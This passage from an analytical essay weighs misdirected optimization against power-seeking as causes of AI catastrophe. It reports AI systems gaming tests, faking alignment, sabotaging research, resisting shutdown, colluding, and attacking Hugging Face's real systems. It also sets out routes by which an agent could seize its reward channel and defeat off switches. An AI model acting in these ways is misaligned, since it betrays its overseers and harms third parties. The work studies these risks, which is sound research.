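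The damage a system can do depends on what it can affect, as the power-seeking side argues, but a system doesn't have to seek that reach. In the monsoon example, governments gave the cooling system influence over the atmosphere. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that systems with direct control over the world, such as those running industrial processes, could cause harm that people might not be able to correct. Some harms also spread by themselves or through other people's systems. Mythos 5 didn't know that the security company existed when it published the software, and the company's own scanner installed it. A pathogen could spread much further. So a side effect could become catastrophic without the system seeking power, but only if people had given it control of something vast or the harm could spread without its help.

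### Tests that could separate the explanations

Side effects should become rarer as systems get better at their tasks if they are mostly mistakes, but they should persist or increase if they come from optimizing incomplete targets, unless developers also improve the targets. The 2026 incidents provide evidence for both explanations. OpenAI's model caused trouble because it was persistent enough to get past a barrier that had stopped earlier models. Only the newest of Anthropic's three models stopped when it identified its target as real, though Anthropic cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison.

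*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, is designed to measure "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless request but does unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files. Earlier tests mostly recorded whether harm occurred, not whether the agent had also completed its task. Recording both matters when comparing agents with different success rates. Suppose a weak agent completes 400 of 1,000 tasks and does damage in 40 of those, while a stronger one completes 900 and does damage in 90. The stronger agent does damage in more than twice as many tasks, but the share of successes that involve damage is 10% for both. If the damage comes from mistakes, this share should fall as agents improve, but if it comes from misdirected optimization, the share shouldn't fall as long as the target stays the same.

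Researchers could also give an agent a job that it could finish sooner by deleting somebody else's file, and vary how much time it would lose by working around the file. An agent that hadn't noticed whose file it was would delete it about equally often whatever the delay. An agent that had noticed but was indifferent would delete it to save even a second. An agent that gave some importance to preserving the file would delete it only if the delay was long enough.

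Researchers could test the power-seeking reply by keeping an agent and its target fixed while gradually giving the agent access to more systems. If the damage grew with that access, even though the agent never tried to get more, a flawed target and a careless grant of power would be enough to explain the damage. If serious damage appeared only after the agent began acquiring access for itself, the reply would be stronger. Researchers would have to run the test in a simulation, and an agent that recognized the simulation might do damage that it would avoid in the real world.

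## Slow capture by measurable targets

In slow proxy capture, people hand over control themselves, as governments did with the cooling system, but gradually, to systems whose measured results keep improving. Paul Christiano gave the best-known account of this in Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019). Part II instead describes a takeover by systems that seek influence.

### From easy targets to failed repairs

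Christiano starts by distinguishing goals that can be pursued by trial and error from goals that can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error won't help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether he decided well. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live good lives.

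Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it lets them try vastly more strategies. They will use proxies for what people care about, and these will work for a while before they come apart from the true objective:

| Who relies on the proxy | What the proxy measures | How systems eventually raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
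| Investors who want to do good | Their sense of having an impact | Advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had one |
| Police | Complaints and how safe people say they feel | Hiding failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens |
| Legislators | Whether laws seem to solve problems | Weakening people's ability to see the problems |

At first people notice these failures, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. For example, a city might add a survey of residents after finding that its police software discourages complaints. The software then finds ways to improve the survey results. After a few more rounds, the city can no longer follow what the software is doing, so it buys a second system to look for manipulation. But the city has to judge that system by a proxy too, perhaps how confident its inspectors feel. In Christiano's last step, large attempts at repair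 meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals."

People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Many vaguely sense it, but their reform movements are poorly aimed. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, and for a time people do get richer. Eventually, human values are just one of many influences on the future, and not an especially strong one.

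In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Christiano said that this was not his central forecast. He thought people would probably manage to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Part I describes what happens if they don't, and he acknowledged that the period it describes might be brief. One commenter argued that such half-way outcomes are unstable, because people who have fairly well-behaved AI will use it to improve the rest and undo the manipulation, while people who have lost the power to undo it will go on to lose nearly all control. On this view, slow proxy capture ends in either repair or takeover, so the account needs a reason why repair would fail.

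### Vinegar and crime figures

People have often noticed bad proxies and dropped them. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* gives the example of George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for solving large optimization problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went back to eating sensibly.

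Dantzig's experience shows that people can decline to follow a powerful new optimizer's recommendations. But declining was easy in his case because the errors were absurd, he could see them before he ate anything, nobody made money from the vinegar, and no rival could gain an advantage over him by drinking it.

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives a police example that is closer to what Christiano had in mind. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Clarke reports that CompStat made cities much safer at first, but also led officers to leave crimes out of the records and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders. In one year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%. If the officers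 were right, 60 crimes were still happening for every 100 before, and only 20 of them appeared in the figures.

Clarke thinks the tampering was discovered partly because outsiders can more or less understand how human institutions work, and he worries that AI systems will be harder to understand. Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, replied that researchers can inspect a machine-learning system far more closely than a human brain, so replacing individual officials with such systems need not make institutions harder to understand. Another commenter pointed out that it is easier to learn why an editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed a post to a particular user, because the editor and colleagues who make similar decisions can answer questions. Shah accepted that a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than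 the institution.

### Clarke's five mechanisms

Clarke wrote the post because Christiano had not explained clearly why people couldn't stop the process in time. He proposes five mechanisms of lock-in. The first three would delay a repair, and the last two are meant to explain why the delay becomes permanent.

Short-term incentives can push organizations to use AI on a flawed target, because those that refuse may lose out to those that don't. Suppose ten insurers can each let an AI system settle claims and reward it for low payouts. Each insurer that does so saves $3 million a year but reduces public trust in insurance, which costs all ten insurers $1 million each. Adopting the system therefore gains an insurer $2 million, whatever the others do. If all ten adopt it, each saves $3 million but loses $10 million. Clarke's own example is software that predicts where crime will happen and is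 biased against people of colour. A police chief who sees the problem may keep the software anyway, because dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime. Shah doubted the example because it isn't obvious that people would prefer more crime, higher costs and only human bias.

**Regulatory capture.** People who profit from the systems will resist limits on them. Clarke cites Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were considering new rules.

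Defenders of the systems will be able to cite rising figures, because the systems are optimizing those figures. Critics may have only a vague feeling that life is worse than it could be. Even people who want to act together may disagree about whether there is a problem.

Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would attack the research, but they would be very unlikely to give up electricity. Societies could come to depend on AI in the same way. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies would close many of the schools that train people for those jobs, and removing the systems would become harder each year.

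**AI opposition.** An AI system has a reason to prevent any reform that would lower its score. How far it would go depends on the kind of system. Clarke imagines a police system that tries to minimize complaints by the end of each day. A long advertising campaign against complaining wouldn't help it do that, but it might give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general planner could divide a reform movement or cut funding for research on better targets. Clarke therefore thinks a world of narrow AI services would be safer. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that companies and governments have strong incentives to build general planners, because long-term planning is so useful to whoever controls the planner.

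Shah expected lock-in mainly because of dependency and AI opposition, and thought the other three mechanisms mattered less. Clarke's historical examples support this ranking:

| Precedent | Mechanisms Clarke sees at work | What made it hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Incentives, capture, ambiguity | Physical changes to the climate |
| The spread of farming, which may have made life worse for thousands of years | Incentives, dependency | Populations too large to feed by foraging, and lost skills |
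| British colonization of New Zealand | Incentives, ambiguity, opposition | Broken agreements, confiscation of land and war |

New Zealand is the closest match to Christiano's story. Māori tribes that traded with the British got guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with those that had them. Each tribe was better off trading, but together they sold land on very bad terms. Once the British were established, they took more through manipulation and force. New Zealand is therefore a good precedent for people gradually losing control, but a poor one for losing it without power-seeking, since the settlers wanted the land.

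Farming is the better precedent for lock-in that nobody planned. A village that had grown too large to live by foraging couldn't go back, even if no one tried to stop it. But farming societies also displaced foragers by force, and few people would now call the invention of farming a catastrophe. Clarke calls his precedents far from decisive. He chose them because the mechanisms had worked, and he suggests that others look for cases where the mechanisms failed. Leaded petrol is a candidate, because governments eventually got rid of it even though industry defended it, the harm was hard to see and motorists depended on it.

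It is also unclear how bad the locked-in world would be. Clarke's possibilities range from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's but far short of what people could have achieved. He thinks Christiano had in mind a world better than the present one, in which human values are only one force among many. Another commenter thought this too hopeful, because almost no simple target is maximized by a world where people live good lives. The disagreement is about how far the optimization would go, which again raises the question of how far a flawed proxy can be optimized before it fails.

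### The rebuttal

*My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021) lists "you get what you measure" separately from the treacherous turn, in which a system with the wrong goals behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. A reader posting as Mauricio questioned this separation, arguing that nobody had made a prominent case for a "you get what you measure" catastrophe that didn't also involve a treacherous turn. He noted that Christiano's own story relies on optimizers that oppose attempts at repair.

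A fuller rebuttal appeared as a comment under a later part of Nanda's overview. The commenter asked whether any of Clarke's mechanisms could plausibly produce an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI without AI systems that seek power, and concluded that none could:

- Short-term incentives and genuine ambiguity cause trouble today, but the commenter saw no reason why they would be much worse in hundreds of years. They explain a delay, which is not the same as lock-in.
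- Regulatory capture puts AI in the hands of people with bad values. That may be a serious danger, but making AI systems do what their operators intend wouldn't remove it.
- Dependency explains why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using AI with a bad target. YouTube's recommendation system began by maximizing clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback without shutting it down.
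- AI opposition is power-seeking.

Most importantly, dependency on AI locks in a bad target only if it makes the system hard to repair as well as hard to remove. Clarke asks whether people could give up electricity, but they can replace a coal plant with wind turbines without doing so. Likewise, a society that can't run its hospitals without AI may still be able to change what the AI aims at.

The rebuttal is weaker where it treats the mechanisms separately, because Clarke presents them as working together. To correct a target, someone has to see that it is wrong, know what would be better and have the authority to change it. Ambiguity makes the error harder to see, deskilling makes a better target harder to identify, and competition discourages people from using the authority they have. For example, doctors who have never treated patients without an AI system may be unable to tell that it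 is neglecting something. All of this can happen without the system resisting correction. But the combined effect would still have to get worse over time for a society to lose the ability to correct its mistakes, since one that takes fifty years to correct a mistake still has that ability.

A delay can also become permanent if the damage done in the meantime cannot be undone. Climate change is an example, because greenhouse gases keep affecting the climate after people have agreed to stop emitting them. In asking about the next few hundred years, the commenter assumes that people will still be alive and able to act at the end of them.

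The commenter later edited the comment to qualify its conclusion. Part of "you get what you measure" is the idea that sufficiently strong optimization for one goal is very bad for other goals, and the commenter came to see this as a slightly different framing of power-seeking risk in general, rather than a special case of it. A respondent agreed with the main argument and called catastrophic versions of the story "a subset/framing/whatever" of misaligned power-seeking, which they described as the main way the problem gets locked in. Otherwise, the respondent said, measurable targets might keep people from using AI to improve things like government, but this would be a missed opportunity rather than an existential risk.

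The edit weakens the rebuttal more than it may seem to. If slow capture were only a special case of power-seeking, the power-seeking account would be the more general one. But if the two are different framings of the same danger, people who blame the target can just as easily claim power-seeking as part of their account, and the choice of name explains nothing. The rebuttal then depends on the factual claim that people can repair a badly aimed system unless the system stops them.

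### Lock-in without a power-seeking system

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, challenges that claim in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) with a story he calls the production web. Competing companies automate their management, and later the rest of their work. Automated companies can make deals with one another much faster than companies run by people, so they grow and increasingly trade among themselves. Output rises sharply, but the people who nominally own and direct the companies can no longer follow what they do or tell whether it is good for humanity. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air, until people can't survive.

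No company in the story needs to want this outcome, which is permanent because everyone dies. Each company, like the insurers that let AI settle their claims, contributes a small part of the damage and gains much more from the extra output than it loses. Critch stresses that the process doesn't depend on which companies take part, because if one holds back, another takes over its business.

A sceptic can reply that the owners would want to know if their companies were destroying the air supply. AI advisers that served them well would warn them, and the owners could ask governments to intervene. For the story to work, either the advisers must be misaligned too or the owners and governments must fail to act on the warning. Mauricio thought that a failure to act on the warning wasn't really an alignment problem, because every AI system might be doing what its user wanted. Nanda answered that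 he would count any technical work that reduced the risk, including work to help groups of people and AI systems cooperate. The two agreed that they were mostly arguing about words.

The distinction matters to the search for a common cause. The production web resembles misdirected optimization, since competition selects for output and gives no weight to preserving the air. But nobody chose output as a stand-in for what people value, so "proxy" has a looser meaning here than it does for a reward model. The companies also gain enormous control over resources, although none of them sets out to take it from humanity. Critch's story shows how humans could lose power without any system seeking it, if governments also fail to stop the companies, which they are far more able to do than any single competitor is.

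*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, tries to explain why governments might fail. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and a ruler who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. As AI replaces human work and thought, these incentives weaken even if no laws change.

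Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one area of society, they become more likely to lose it in others. Suppose automated companies come to pay most of a country's taxes. They can then press for rules that suit them, and pay for media that present those rules as sensible. Voters who might have objected have less money, less influence over what they read and no jobs from which to strike. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence over society, effectively irreversibly, without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any coordinated bid for power by AI systems.

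One objection is that people would still own the companies and hold the votes. Pensioners often have considerable political influence even though they do no work. If AI systems faithfully represented their users, people might even defend their interests better than they do now. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and human courts and police protect their savings. It is uncertain whether ownership and votes would still protect people once nobody needed their work, because no society has tried it.

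This account answers the rebuttal more directly than Clarke's mechanisms do, because it gives a reason other than AI resistance why the ability to correct mistakes would decline over time. But it is weaker support for misdirected optimization as a common cause than it first appears, because the central change is a loss of bargaining power, which could happen even if each system's target were sound. Flawed targets make things worse, since AI systems may be more aggressive than human staff in pursuing institutional goals that conflict with people's interests.

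### A flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training appears to have raised the ratings partly by producing answers that pleased people without helping them.

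OpenAI's checks before release were mostly encouraging. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model. This conflict between good figures and vague unease is a small case of what Clarke calls genuine ambiguity.

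Users quickly complained once the model was released, and shared examples of its flattery. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day, and the whole episode lasted less than a week.

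People who blame the target can point out that the fault came from a measurable stand-in for what users need, and that the company's own figures supported the release. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to gain control. Those who blame power-seeking can reply that OpenAI repaired the fault quickly. The model did nothing to stop OpenAI from replacing it, so the flawed target caused only a brief embarrassment, even though hundreds of millions of people used the model.

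Both are right about this case, but we can't use it to choose between them because the conditions for repair were so good. The flattery was blatant enough for ordinary users to recognize, and OpenAI had kept the earlier version and could make the decision alone. If the update had made the model only a little more agreeable, ratings would have risen and fewer people would have complained. The episode is also relevant to the YouTube example. Moving a recommender from clicks to human feedback may improve it, but feedback is another proxy, and a company can replace one flawed target with another whose faults are harder to see.

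### Testing whether people can still make repairs

Researchers could measure directly whether people lose the ability to correct systems they depend on. A city housing department, for example, might use an AI system to handle requests for repairs and score it by how many requests it closes. In a realistic simulation, researchers could introduce a fault that makes the system close requests without fixing anything, and record how long the staff take to notice it and put it right. They could vary how much the staff depend on the system and whether it can influence what managers see:

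| | Managers get their information independently | The system writes the managers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Staff still handle some requests by hand | Repair should be fast | Slow repair would point to the system's influence |
| Staff have long stopped handling requests | Slow repair would point to dependency | Slow repair only here would mean that both matter |

Slow repair in the bottom left cell would count against the claim that people can fix badly aimed systems unless the systems stop them. If repair were slow only when the system wrote the reports, the rebuttal would look stronger, although a misleading report isn't necessarily a bid for control. Training might simply have taught the system that managers like good news. To check, researchers could tell the system that if the next report is good, the city will count the project as a success and replace the system. A system that had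 learned to please managers would still report good news, while one trying to keep its position would have a reason to find problems.

A simulation can't reproduce twenty years of lost skills, so cities and hospitals would also need to test themselves. They could switch off their AI systems for a day in a few randomly chosen offices each year and see how well the staff cope. They could also inspect a random sample of cases without using the system's figures, and record how long each serious fault had gone unnoticed. If faults went unnoticed for longer each year while the official figures improved, that would be early evidence of slow proxy capture. If dependence grew but staff went on finding and fixing faults as quickly as before, the argument for lock-in through dependency would be much weaker.

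Such tests would be less useful for studying competition between companies or countries. A hospital's managers may know how to repair its system and still decide not to, because the repair would make its waiting times look worse than those of a nearby hospital. Researchers could look for this by comparing places where one authority sets the target for everyone with places where each organization chooses its own. If known faults persisted only in the second group, the obstacle would be competition, and a common rule could remove it as long as governments were willing and able to enforce the rule.

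## Takeover as a route to a high score

Power-seeking looks most convincing as an explanation of catastrophe in a takeover, because AI systems seize control instead of being given it by people, as mostly happens in slow proxy capture. Anyone who attributes a takeover to misdirected optimization has to show that a system could seize control just because it was pursuing a high score.

### Taking control of the reward

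In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give the most detailed argument that seeking a high score could lead an AI to take over. They argue that an agent that has to learn its goal from rewards can never tell the reward apart from whatever the reward stands for. The same argument underlies the example of the agent that tampered with its temperature sensor.

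Suppose an AI system runs a city's water-treatment plant. Every evening an inspector tests the water and types a score between 0 and 1 into a tablet, and the system receives that number as its reward. What the system has seen so far fits two theories equally well, one that its reward depends on how clean the water is and the other that it depends on the number in the tablet. Any experiment that separates the two theories will support the second, because the reward is always the number in the tablet.

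The system might run the experiment even if it thinks the tablet theory is unlikely. Suppose clean water brings an average reward of 0.8 a day, and the system gives the tablet theory a 1% chance. If the theory is false, the system loses a day's reward by running the experiment. If it is true, the system can get a reward of 1 a day from then on.

| Days the system plans for | Expected gain from the experiment | Expected cost |
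|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.8 |

A system that plans ten days ahead should leave the tablet alone, but one that plans for decades should try changing the number.

After that, the system would lose its reward if anyone replaced the tablet or switched the system off, so it has a reason to prevent both. More energy and equipment could always make the reward slightly safer, because no defence is perfect. According to a University of Oxford summary, the researchers conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving them none to grow food. This partly answers Thorstad's objection that agents may not want enough power to disempower humanity, because this agent always gains a little from more power.

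This route from a proxy to takeover is direct and doesn't require the proxy to omit anything people care about. Even if the inspector's score captured everything people want from their water, the system would still have a reason to seize the tablet, so a better measure wouldn't prevent this kind of takeover.

### Six assumptions

Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* estimates how likely each of the paper's six assumptions is to fail. The estimates are for very advanced agents whose developers haven't tried to avoid the problem.

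| Assumption | Chance that it fails for a given share of agents |
|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of theories about its surroundings | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of them |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
| It has no strong built-in bias against the tablet theory | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
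| It can test the theories against each other cheaply | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| If nobody could find a theoretical reason why a feat is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
| It can beat weaker opponents, such as people, whenever winning is possible | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

Cohen deliberately chose optimistic numbers, and warns readers not to infer his real ranking from them. He gives a 20% chance to governments successfully banning dangerous agents, 28% to a smaller group stopping everyone from deploying them, 3% to developers all being careful, and 10% to at least one assumption failing for every dangerous agent. Because these outcomes could overlap, they give people at most a 61% chance of survival, and so at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Like Carlsmith's much lower figure, this estimate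 comes from personal guesses. It also covers only AI capable of taking over the world, which Cohen doesn't expect merely human-level systems to be.

The assumption about bias looks weakest. Cohen concedes that a program that had seen only chessboards would strongly favour the theory that reward comes from winning at chess, because a theory about Earth, a computer and a memory cell is far more complicated. But he expects agents that do useful work to have detailed models of the real world, in which the tablet theory is not much more complicated than its rival. An agent that dismissed it without evidence would probably dismiss other reasonable theories too, which would make it less capable. In the water example, an agent that plans for 10,000 days should run the experiment even if it gives the tablet theory only a 1-in-2,000 chance.

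Turner objects that training on a reward need not produce a system that wants reward, so an agent could know that the tablet determines its reward and still care about the water. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then do that. Cohen argues that once the agent has learned this method, it will try the method elsewhere and find that it works there too.

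Turner had also pointed out that most people don't devote their lives to stimulating the reward systems in their brains. Cohen attributes this to innate instincts, which give people goals they didn't learn from reward. This explanation is a problem for his own argument, because today's language models aren't pure reinforcement learners either, and what they learn from text could give them other aims. The video-game example shows that a very general agent must be able to pursue reward deliberately, but not that it would do so everywhere.

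The experiment also requires an agent that keeps learning from rewards while it works, which many current systems don't do. Cohen accepts that those systems couldn't run the experiment, but he expects developers to want agents that keep learning because they will be more capable.

He doubts that some popular safeguards would work. An off switch might fail because the agent could start another program to guard its reward before people used the switch. Penalizing the agent for making its starting state unreachable might make matters worse, because control over the world would help it keep that state within reach. He is more hopeful about agents that optimize only for the near future, like the system that planned for ten days.

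In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a similar route in a world where AI systems run factories, write most software and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. People understand few of the decisions, so developers train the systems on results. A system could raise its measured results by flattering a rater, breaking a test, falsifying a log or taking over a server to hide an error. At the extreme, many systems could together disempower people, and nobody could then go back and lower the systems' scores.

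Language models already exploit flaws in their tests, but Christiano doesn't expect them to progress steadily from small deceptions to large ones. If people catch and punish each deception, any deception short of takeover lowers the score. Training could then produce a system that doesn't cheat, or one that cheats only when nobody can catch it, and he doesn't know which is more likely. If he is right, a lack of medium-sized incidents would not be very reassuring. He thinks that if the danger is real, clear experimental evidence will probably appear before a takeover.

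### When a high score is a route to power

The water system seeks power to get a high score, whereas Part II of *What failure looks like* describes systems that get high scores to gain power. Christiano treats training as a search through many possible ways of behaving, some of which involve seeking influence. Once an influence-seeking system understands its situation, it will do well in training so that people release and trust it. Its score could then be as good as that of a system that wants what its developers want.

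Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for worry is that many goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a much narrower target. Turner's theorem is an attempt to make this idea precise. One reason for reassurance is that training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear nearly every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

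Influence-seeking would also be hard to remove. If developers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed well behaved, the best way for a system to gain influence would be to seem well behaved. Testers could detect the pretence only if they understood something that the system didn't. Developers would eventually need AI to test very capable systems, and the testing systems could be seeking influence too.

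In Christiano's story, these systems stay useful until society can no longer recover from many of them failing together. That point might come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when the failure of a few automated systems causes others to fail. People could also lose control without noticing. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. One commenter worried that such descriptions lead readers to overlook the role of force. The commenter argued that AI systems would need to control humanity's weapons to keep power if people united against them.

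Christiano says there is no "clean line" between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. The two may look alike to the people they harm, but they call for different remedies. For the first, developers could protect the tablet from the water system, or give the system no reward to protect. Neither measure would help against a system that wanted influence for its own sake and sought a high score only so that it would be deployed.

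### True by definition

Suppose an AI system that prepares tax returns has acquired the goal of filling the world with copies of a particular poem. It prepares flawless returns for ten years so that its developers won't find out and retrain it. Then it and its copies take control. Nobody asked it to care about the poem, and no score measured how many copies of the poem existed.

If any target that differs from what people value counts as misdirected, misdirected optimization covers this case. But it then also covers every other takeover by a misaligned system, so the account is true by definition. Saying that misdirected optimization caused the takeover would add only that the system was good at getting something people didn't want, and those who blame power-seeking already accept that.

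Proponents can avoid this objection by narrowing the definition. They could count a target only if somebody set or measured it as a stand-in for what people value, and count a harm only if the harmful act raised the score on that stand-in. Their account of takeover could then turn out to be false, but it would no longer cover every case:

| Case | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
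| The water system seizes the tablet | Covered | Covered |
| The coin collector runs past the coin | Covered | Not covered, because this earns nothing |
| An influence-seeking system takes over after its release | Covered | Not covered, because influence was never the measure |
| The tax system fills the world with a poem | Covered | Not covered, because nobody measured poems |

A compromise would be to count any goal that training favoured because it went along with high scores. This would include the coin collector and the influence-seeking system, but it would again cover nearly anything a trained system might want, because every goal that survives training must have been compatible with high enough scores.

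The narrow definition therefore leaves out hidden goals, which many researchers consider the most dangerous kind. Proponents could broaden the definition to cover all of the danger of takeover, but their account would then no longer make predictions.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from cheating

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that ordinary cheating can lead to misbehaviour that does not raise a model's score. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) introduced a pretrained language model to ways of cheating on programming tests, either by training it on documents that described them or by mentioning them in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process where such cheating was possible.

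The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave elsewhere. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked for help with a project on detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat-like conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

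The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. They think that the model normally associates cheating with being untrustworthy in general, so training it to cheat strengthens other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat weakens this association.

Both versions of the model learned to exploit the same flawed tests, yet one misbehaved much more than the other, so the flaw in the score can't by itself explain the misbehaviour. On the narrow definition, the cheating is misdirected optimization but the sabotage isn't, because the sabotage didn't raise the model's score. However, preventing the cheating also prevented most of the other misbehaviour, so by repairing their tests, developers may also be able to reduce some dangers outside the narrow definition.

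The experiment can't show how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers taught the model to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work.

### Staying on to finish the task

In 2025 researchers also disagreed about whether some language models were already trying to preserve themselves. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown.

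Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that these instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish the problems. When they rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested, including o3. The models also complied when they had no task to finish.

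In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade tested more models and prompt wordings and found that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs under some conditions. Their resistance depended on how clearly they were told to allow the shutdown and how strongly the prompt implied that their survival was at stake.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results are good evidence that o3 didn't value survival for its own sake, but the power-seeking account doesn't require that it did. Instrumental convergence predicts that a system will try to keep running when this helps it finish its task, which is how o3 behaved. Because o3 could have been protecting itself and finishing its task at the same time, asking which it was doing can't settle the wider dispute.

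The success of the clearer instructions is more informative. A system with a settled aim of staying in control wouldn't abandon that aim because of one sentence in a prompt. The sentence changed o3's priorities, which supports the view that the original instructions were at fault. But o3 gave up only a few maths problems by obeying, and a system with much more to lose might ignore the same sentence.

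### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag" as proof. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, describes what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took part in the investigation.

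OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release.

The trouble usually began with a task that an agent couldn't complete. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in. But they had read a paper about the test, and believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that got the flag improperly.

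OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they imagined. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, which looked for ways to replace the practice programs, falsify records or interfere with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work.

In late July, before METR's report, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and counted every reason that appeared in each agent's reasoning:

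| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents appeared to act mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or earlier records. These figures are rough because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the agents and had no time to check its work in detail. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that it had described them too charitably.

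The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents already using the shared message board, more than 90% joined the attack. Across all of the roughly 1,300 records, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

### What each account makes of the attack

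OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. That description is consistent with both accounts.

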